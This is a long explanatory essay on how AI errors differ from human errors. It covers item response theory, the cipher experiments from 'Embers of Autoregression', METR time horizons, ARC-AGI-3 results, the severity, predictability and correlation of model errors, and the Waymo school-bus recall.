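Research in other areas has also found the gap between knowing something and using it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three fairly small open models on short stories about people. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B identified a character's mental state 99.4 percent of the time, but correctly predicted what the character would do only 28.9 percent of the time and correctly judged the behaviour only 26.2 percent of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent, and the two lower scores show that the model was systematically wrong on those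 tasks. It might, for example, have assumed that characters know everything the reader knows. The three scores average 51.5 percent, and anyone who saw only that figure might conclude that the model was guessing throughout. On two other benchmarks the gap was much smaller, and in one case it was reversed.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested language models in a market game. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30 percent of the time but carried one out in only 1 of 135 judgements. GPT-5-mini carried out correct strategies more often. In one condition it described them and carried them out at the same low rate, 25.9 percent. In another it described them 33.3 percent of the time and carried them out 11.1 percent of the time.

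*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes such gaps to the structure of language models, arguing that explaining a principle and carrying it out depend on separate pathways that are not automatically connected. Experiments by Saxena and colleagues are evidence against treating this as a fixed limit. When they added a sentence to the prompt reminding Llama of the character's mental state, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 28.9 to 63.2 percent. The pathways may well be separate, but the reminder was often enough to connect them. Giving Llama solved examples from the same scenarios instead raised its prediction accuracy to 66.0 percent but lowered its accuracy at judging the behaviour from 26.2 to 14.0 percent.

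## Task difficulty for people and for language models

A language model can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme and then rhyme "soft" with "out", even though explaining a rule usually seems harder than following it. People tend to place tasks on a single scale of difficulty and assume that anyone who can do the hard ones can also do the easy ones. A teacher who watches a pupil finish a long division, for example, won't go back to check single-digit sums. For the same reason, people expect a program that can solve graduate physics problems to be able to count the words in a list.

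### One scale of difficulty

*Item response theory*, the statistical theory behind many standardised tests, makes this assumption precise. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73 percent when ability is one point above difficulty, and to 95 percent when it is three points above. The Elo formula for games has the same form, with an opponent in place of the item.

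Under the formula, an item with a lower b is easier for every test-taker. Test-takers can get different numbers of items right, but the order of difficulty is the same for all of them. The invented example below breaks that rule. The person's ability is set at 0, which fixes each item's difficulty, and the last column gives the ability that would explain the model's result on that item.

| Item | Person | Model | Difficulty for the person | Ability implied by the model's result |
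|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the words in a list | 90% | 30% | −2.2 | −3.0 |
| Contract law question | 60% | 60% | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Organic chemistry question | 30% | 90% | 0.8 | 3.0 |

People and the language model both average 60 percent. In the Rasch model, the total score determines the ability estimate θ, so the language model also gets a θ of 0. The formula then predicts that it will count correctly 90 percent of the time, but it does so 30 percent of the time. No other value of θ fits its results either, because the formula always makes counting the easiest of the three tasks.

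Test developers call this *differential item functioning*. It is a failure of measurement invariance in a single item, meaning that test-takers of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, a maths problem that depends on the rules of cricket might be easier for British pupils than for equally able American pupils. To detect it, developers need other items that work the same way in both groups, so that they can tell which test-takers have equal ability. This requirement is a serious difficulty in comparing people with models. In the example, using the law question as the reference gives the model an ability of 0, while using the counting question gives it −3.0 and makes its legal knowledge look like the anomaly.

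Researchers often call an uneven ability profile like the model's *jagged*. People's abilities are uneven too. A chemist may know no law, for example, but other people know roughly where to expect gaps in a chemist's knowledge, and almost all chemists can count.

### Failures predicted from the training objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tried to work out which tasks would be hard for language models before testing them. They started from the way developers train these models, which is mostly *autoregression*, or predicting the next word of a text from the words before it. A model trained this way should produce the most probable output for a given input. By Bayes' rule, that is the output with the highest value of

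P(input | output) · P(output)

The second factor is how probable the output is as text in general. It affects the model's answer even when only one answer is right, as in decoding a cipher. With perfect estimates, the first factor would be zero for every other answer, and the second would make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are never perfect, so several answers keep some probability, and the model will favour those that are more common as text.

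McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions from this. Models should do worse when the right answer is improbable text. They should also do worse on rare tasks, because having fewer training examples makes their estimates less accurate. Improbable inputs should cause errors too, but less often.

Their main example was the shift cipher, which moves every letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". There are 25 possible shifts, and the same method decodes them all. On the web, however, three shifts are much more common than the rest: 1, the obvious choice for explaining the cipher; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers.

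The researchers told GPT-4 which shift they had used, showed it an example and gave it 100 ordinary sentences to decode for each shift. It decoded 82 percent correctly with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded under 3 percent with each of the other 22 shifts, including 2 percent with a shift of 2. Its wrong answers were often fluent. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

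In a second experiment, the researchers kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences, but 13 percent of those in which the researchers had replaced some words with unlikely ones and shuffled the result into nonsense.

Other pairs of tasks showed the same effect of rarity:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rarer version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
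| Make a word from a list of words | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Descending | 80% | Ascending | 82% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last row is a useful check because web pages mention the two orders about equally often. GPT-4 did about equally well on both.

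The results for different shifts clearly show a non-human failure, because anyone who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 by counting along the alphabet can also decode a shift of 2. The effect of improbable sentences is less clearly non-human. GPT-4 once gave "changed" where the correct word was "chanted", and a person working quickly might make the same mistake, since people also use context when they read.

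McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for models, not that models can't do them. They mostly used plain prompts that did not tell GPT-4 to work step by step, so the scores understate what it could have done. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covered five models. One of them, Claude 3, did well on some rare cipher shifts but still did especially well on a shift of 13.

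In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same team (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found that most of the gap between common and rare tasks had disappeared. On the acronym task, o1 scored 100 percent with first letters and 99.9 percent with second letters. The gap returned when they made the tasks harder. For instance, when every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at putting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable.

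Even where o1 was equally accurate on the common and rare versions of a task, it sometimes produced far more text before answering the rare one. So the order of difficulty that the theory predicts partly remained, although many of the failures disappeared. For someone who only needs correct acronyms, the reduction in failures matters much more.

There seem to be no published scores on these tasks for the leading models of late 2026. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a study of automatically written instructions, tests shift ciphers, but only on models from 2024 and early 2025. The instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained how to wrap around the alphabet. This suggests that some of the older models could decode rare shifts but did not do so without help. Current models are much better than o1 at long chains of reasoning, so they probably decode simple ciphers well.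 It is unknown whether rare shifts still take them more steps than common ones.

### Errors on questions that people consider easy

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied whether models had become dependable on questions people consider easy. Their questions were more ordinary than decoding a shift cipher, which few users need to do. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA models, and BLOOM, a family built by a scientific collaboration. Some were trained only to predict text, while others were also trained to follow instructions.

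The questions covered addition, anagrams, the geography of cities, science, and editing tasks such as changing the times in a schedule. Each had a difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of average people expected to get it wrong. The researchers based this on the number of carried digits for addition and the number of letters for anagrams, then adjusted the figures to match people's expectations in a survey. Unscrambling "efe" has a difficulty of 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 has a difficulty of 35. The researchers gave the models every question in 15 phrasings.

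The models' accuracy fell as tasks got harder for people, and the correlation was high for every model family and subject except BLOOM on addition. So a single scale of difficulty described these models fairly well on average.

There was no level of difficulty for people below which the models were safe to rely on, except in science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on a range of easy questions. No LLaMA model got 60 percent of even the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and hardly at all on easy ones.

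The larger models with more training were correct more often, and rephrasing a question changed their answers less. The paper's title describes them as "less reliable" for two other reasons. They often gave a plausible wrong answer where older models had avoided the question, and how difficult people found a question predicted the instruction-trained models' errors less well.

That second change can happen without any new failures on easy questions. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of easy questions and 20 percent of hard ones right, and its successor gets 85 and 75 percent. The successor is better at both, but difficulty is now a much weaker predictor of which answers will be wrong. The evidence from Zhou and colleagues therefore shows that errors on easy questions persisted as models improved, not that models got worse at them. People may make some of those errors too, given that they expected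 18 percent of the population to fail on "efe".

There is little later evidence. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models, but hand-picked examples can't show how common the failures are. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that frontier models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act, and that in several settings larger models are more incoherent than smaller ones. This suggests that failures on long tasks will often be erratic, but it doesn't show how often current models fail on short questions that almost everyone can answer.

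### Working time as a measure of difficulty

Survey estimates and digit counts don't work for a task such as fixing a large program. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long a human expert would take over each task, and then fit a curve for each model that relates this time to the model's chance of success. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve passes 50 percent. If t is the human time and h is the horizon, the curve is

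P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1 and a horizon of one hour, a model succeeds at 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

This is the item response formula with an adjustable slope. The logarithm of h is the model's ability, and the logarithm of t is the task's difficulty. But the difficulty is based entirely on how long people take, so the method works only to the extent that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

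By this measure, progress has been very fast. METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that time horizons on mainly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation.

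A model with a horizon of 27 hours can still fail at tasks that take a person an hour. With β = 1, the curve predicts failure on about 4 percent of one-hour tasks, but it doesn't show which ones. If the model always failed at a task that nearly every programmer could finish in five minutes, that task would count as one bad result among many good ones.

Statisticians have begun to check how well human time predicts model failure. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a flexible curve instead. METR's assumption held fairly well for most task lengths, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems than shorter ones. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier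 than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The human times are also uncertain, particularly for long tasks. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

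In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So the evidence that horizons are growing quickly is stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon length.

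### Checkable answers and uneven progress

The time a task takes people also doesn't reflect how easily its answers can be checked, which matters a great deal in training. Developers now improve models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them. McCoy and colleagues based their argument on the training objective of word prediction, but they note that a full analysis has to consider every kind of training a model has had. Their argument also applies to this newer training, so models should improve fastest at tasks with checkable answers, even when other tasks take people no longer.

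Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's November tests included work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

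Two tasks that take an expert about the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. This unevenness is different from failure on simple questions, since neither task is easy for people. METR also reports progress on tasks that are hard to score, so the difference may be in how quickly models improve at each kind of task.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, argued that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and training can provide exact feedback. It also argued that the models remain limited to the kinds of reasoning they have practised, and it considered "jagged intelligence" an imprecise name for this pattern. Results on the foundation's new test soon gave evidence of how long one of these limitations would last.

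### ARC-AGI-3 and a gap that closed

The ARC tests are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as an important characteristic of the tasks, and reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private tasks of the first version. If current methods could not reproduce some human abilities, tests like these would be a natural place to see it.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

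The score depends on how efficiently a system learns. For each completed level it is

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline, the median number among people who completed that level. A system that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25 percent. Later levels count for more, there is a limit on the credit for beating people, and an unfinished level scores zero.

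At the launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. A system would score about the same by completing only the first of five levels, as efficiently as people, in 4 of the 55 games used for testing. Scores were this low mainly because the models failed to complete most levels, not because of the squared formula. The testers stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions, so each completed level earned at least 4 percent of full credit.

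*ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve 100 percent of the games, but this means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, though in many games six or more did. The human baseline also excludes anyone who failed the level. An average person would therefore score well below 100 percent, but presumably far above the models of March 2026.

The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Then scores rose very quickly. These are the figures from the launch and from the results page that ARC Prize maintains:

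| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The scores come from two test setups. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the standard setup is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup uses features the developer built for its own model. For GPT-6 Astra, these features preserve hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on the adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 70.3 percent and 100 percent.

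The standard setup is closer to the conditions in March, so the fairest measure of the change is the rise from 0.5 to 70.3 percent. Nobody knows what Opus 4.6 would have scored with an adapted setup of this kind, but an early experiment suggests the conditions already mattered. With a program that outside researchers had tailored to a few of the public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but stayed at 0 on another.

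On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Once a model had worked out the rules of a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected efficiency to still distinguish people from AI even after models could complete the games.

The scores don't show why this happened. Developers may have trained their models on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something similar happened with the first two versions of the test, partly because Gemini 3 used the tests' colour numbering without being given it. The designers tried to prevent a repeat by making the private games very different from the public ones, but training on similar games could still have helped. If so, the models may have improved at this type of game without getting better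 at unfamiliar tasks in general. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

These results suggest that a large gap between people and AI on a particular kind of task can close within months. This one closed in less than six, whereas the best competition entry on the first ARC test, from 2019, still scored only 53.5 percent in 2024. A failure found in one generation of models is therefore weak evidence about the next, and anyone who cites one should give the model and the date.

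The gap may not have closed for every model now in use. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model that ARC Prize added to its results in November 2026, scored 96.5 percent on the first ARC test, 81.7 percent on the second and 2.55 percent on the third.

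## Severity, predictability and correlation of errors

An error rate counts every mistake equally. Suppose a bookkeeper and a program each get 50 entries in 1,000 wrong. The bookkeeper's mistakes cost $20 each, $1,000 in total. The program makes 49 mistakes that cost $2 each and one that costs $50,000. Both have an error rate of 5 percent, but the program's mistakes cost about fifty times as much.

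A system can match an expert's error rate and still differ from the expert in the severity, predictability and correlation of its errors, all of which affect risk. *Severity* is how much harm an error does. *Predictability* is how well people can tell where a system will go wrong, which matters because they can check its work where they expect trouble. *Correlation* is the tendency of errors to occur together, as when two reviewers miss the same flaw.

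### Severity

The simplest way to account for severity is to give each error a weight:

severity-weighted error = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

N is the number of cases, and w is zero for a correct answer and larger for more harmful errors. If w is measured in dollars, the bookkeeper's errors cost $1 per entry and the program's cost about $50.

The main results of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, do not weight errors by severity. In its blind comparisons, a model that leaves out a heading and a model that recommends fraud can both lose to the professional, and both losses count equally.

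Patwardhan and colleagues did examine severity in a follow-up on GPT-5. Other experts looked at the work that had lost and rated how bad it was:

| Rating of GPT-5's losing work | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Better than the professional's work after all | 23% |
| Acceptable but weaker | about 48% |
| Bad and unfit for use | about 26% |
| Catastrophic (harmful or dangerously wrong in real use) | about 3% |

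GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 percent, so catastrophic failures made up at most about 2 percent of all its work. Even a rate this low can matter more than the win rate. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5 attempt a task, with a professional reviewing the result and redoing the work if necessary, saves about $54 on a task that would otherwise cost $361. If one catastrophic mistake in every 100 tasks got past the reviewer, and each cost more than $5,400, the saving would disappear. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates leave out the cost of such mistakes.

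The follow-up covered only GPT-5's losses, so it can't show whether GPT-5's failures were worse than those of professionals, who also make catastrophic mistakes. It could also have missed dangerous errors in work that won, since a grader may prefer a polished report with a hidden mistake.

A newer medical benchmark, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026), measures the severity of errors in every answer and compares models with doctors on the same scale. Its 100 cases are based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated an average of about 42 possible actions. An answer could do harm by recommending a bad action or by leaving out a necessary one. A mild error had a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24.

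The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent across 20 recent language models and four clinical AI tools. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Wu and colleagues consider omissions especially dangerous because an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks like a complete one.

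A group of 101 generalist physicians also worked through six of the cases each. They did better when they could consult GPT-5.4, but still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. So severity weighting doesn't always make AI systems look worse than people.

These scores depend on debatable choices. Wu and colleagues chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of models was stable around those values. The weights don't mean that physicians consider a severe error 24 times as bad as a mild one. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if an answer only implied it. Wu and colleagues say the rates should not be read as rates of harm to real patients.

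A weighted average can still hide a rare disaster among many harmless results. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore left safety out of the overall reliability score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and reported it separately. They tested 15 models as *agents*, which take actions such as issuing refunds instead of only answering questions. In simulated customer service, the newest models broke the fewest rules and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which human clerks also do. But this part of the study had only 26 tasks, and five runs of each would probably miss a disaster that happens once in 1,000 tasks.

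### Predictability

People have long experience with human mistakes and have built safeguards against them. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives the example of casinos, which rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same task for too long. Human ignorance also tends to be visible. Someone who makes mistakes in calculus is likely to answer other calculus questions with "I don't know".

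Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors lack these patterns. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it shows no sign of ignorance in either case. If so, familiar safeguards could fail. Rotation wouldn't help because a program doesn't get tired, and a manager who checks only the hard cases would miss mistakes in the easy ones. Schneier and Sanders suggest research on making models' mistakes more human-like and on designing new safeguards for the mistakes that models tend to make. They also want to confine AI decision-making to applications that suit its abilities.

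They overstate how evenly the errors are spread. McCoy and colleagues predicted many failures from how common a task was on the web, and Zhou and colleagues found that models' accuracy fell as questions got harder for people. Researchers can find such patterns with hundreds of test questions, but the patterns are little help to a user who doesn't know about them.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what users expect. They define the *human generalisation function* as

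b(x | x′, f)

An online survey measured how seeing a language model's answer to one question changes people's expectations of its answer to another. Participants estimated the probability that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and logic.

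Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81 percent of the time. Its predictions also suggest that people are more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer (46 percent) than after a right one (32 percent).

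A better model can lead to worse results if people generalise from it wrongly. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. But someone who sees it solve multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects, and if they come up equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong. Someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

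To test real models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict people's confidence in eight of them on many questions, and scored that confidence against the models' answers:

score = y · b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's confidence, and α is the importance of wrong answers relative to right ones. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when confidence reaches α / (1 + α). The table gives the average scores of four of the models, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

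| Model | User needs 50% confidence | User needs 90% | User needs 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best for the least cautious users and worst for the most cautious. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

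But the differences in the last column are tiny. At 99 percent, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and is roughly 1 minus people's average confidence on them. So people would have been about 62 percent confident in GPT-4 where it was wrong, and about 61 percent confident in Alpaca, a much weaker model, where it was wrong. This is good evidence that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's errors than Alpaca's, but weak evidence that they were worse. The models are also old, and people have had much more experience with chatbots since. The survey didn't measure how well participants could predict another person's mistakes.

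A system can also make its errors more predictable by reporting its uncertainty. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 90 right. The first always reports 90 percent confidence. The second reports 100 percent on 80 answers, all of them right, and 50 percent on the other 20, half of them right. Both are *calibrated*, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy. But only the second shows *discrimination*, or higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. Its user can catch all ten errors by checking 20 answers, while the first system's user would have to check all 100.

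Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. Calibration, the match between confidence and actual success rates, had improved noticeably in recent models, which weakens the claim that models give no sign of ignorance. Discrimination, the ability of confidence ratings to separate successes from failures, had generally improved in customer service. It had not generally improved on a broader set of tasks involving web research and files, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Agents also often failed at a task they had solved on another attempt, so one success didn't reliably predict another. The study tested only AI systems, so it doesn't show whether people would have been more consistent.

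### Correlation

If nobody can predict where one model will go wrong, an obvious safeguard is to ask several and take the majority answer. This works very well when their errors are independent. Suppose five reviewers are each wrong 5 percent of the time. The majority is wrong if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12 percent. If the five reviewers are copies with identical errors, the majority is wrong in 5 percent of cases, more than 40 times as often.

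Real reviewers fall between full independence and full agreement. Suppose that in a randomly chosen share ρ of cases, all five reviewers give the same verdict, which is as likely to be right as a single reviewer's, and that they judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is then ρ. For equally accurate reviewers, this equals Cohen's kappa.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Majority wrong |
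|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% |
| 0.2 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 makes the majority wrong about nine times as often as independence would.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with 71 models and four answers per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and also found that mistakes became more similar as capability increased.

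Random choice is a low standard, because a well-written wrong answer attracts people too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, often because it was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote did not always select that model's answer.

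More recent models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and shared errors were 7.7 times as common as they would be if the models erred independently. A majority vote of the three was wrong 6.7 percent of the time, little better than one model alone, compared with about 2 percent if their errors had been independent.

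As with image classifiers, wrong labels could explain some of the shared errors. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 percent of the labels at random and found little change in the correlation. But they ran this check on five weaker models, each tested with two kinds of prompt, and these made many more real errors than stronger models do. When models are right more than 90 percent of the time, a few bad labels could account for a large part of their apparent failures.

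Researchers often express correlation as a number of effective votes. For n reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, this is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The models' errors were so correlated that the nine together had 2.2 effective votes, meaning they were about as informative as 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, though fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time.

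People's errors were much less correlated by this measure, with 5.8 effective votes on the same questions. That comparison favours people, though, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so people could never be wrong as a group. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human range comes from earlier research, and forecasters of any kind tend to err in the same direction when something unexpected happens. A fair comparison would need both groups to answer the same questions, scored against answers that don't depend on either group's opinions.

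Using different models can still help. In the medical study by Wu and colleagues, models did 2.6 percentage points better overall when they reviewed another company's model than when they reviewed themselves. But the strength of the final reviewer mattered more than the mix of models. Hossain and colleagues doubled the number of effective votes by adding five weaker models to six leading ones, yet the three leading models from different companies were more accurate than all eleven together.

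Correlated errors can also do harm when nobody combines the models' answers by voting. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If every firm had picked interviewees at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and careful human recruiters might all have rejected them too. But a good applicant whom one model underrates may have little chance of a fairer assessment at the next firm.

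### Driverless cars

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, runs the same software in thousands of cars, so they can all make the same mistake. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. They had 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than people driving in the same areas, according to a Waymo statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026).

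Waymo's safety page reports 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its figures imply about 50 for human drivers and about three for Waymo. Crashes in which an airbag inflated were down 82 percent. These are the company's own calculations, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion from a smaller sample. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

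In 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that in some circumstances a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus would set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo noted that it had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses.

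The fault affected software released from August 20, 2025 until a new version came out on November 5, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after a report of one such incident. It reasoned that similar incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. At that rate, they drove roughly 22 million miles between the two releases. The school district in Austin, Texas, had videos of 20 illegal passes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing*.

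Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, so this failure may not be unique to machines. Unlike human error, though, a single software release could introduce the same fault across a whole fleet. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Shared software also makes errors easier to correct. Every car had the new version by November 17, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, while nobody could retrain that many human drivers in under two weeks. Waymo said that the fault had caused no reported injuries and that its cars were now better than people at handling school buses. Since the illegal passes didn't lead to crashes, they wouldn't appear in crash statistics.

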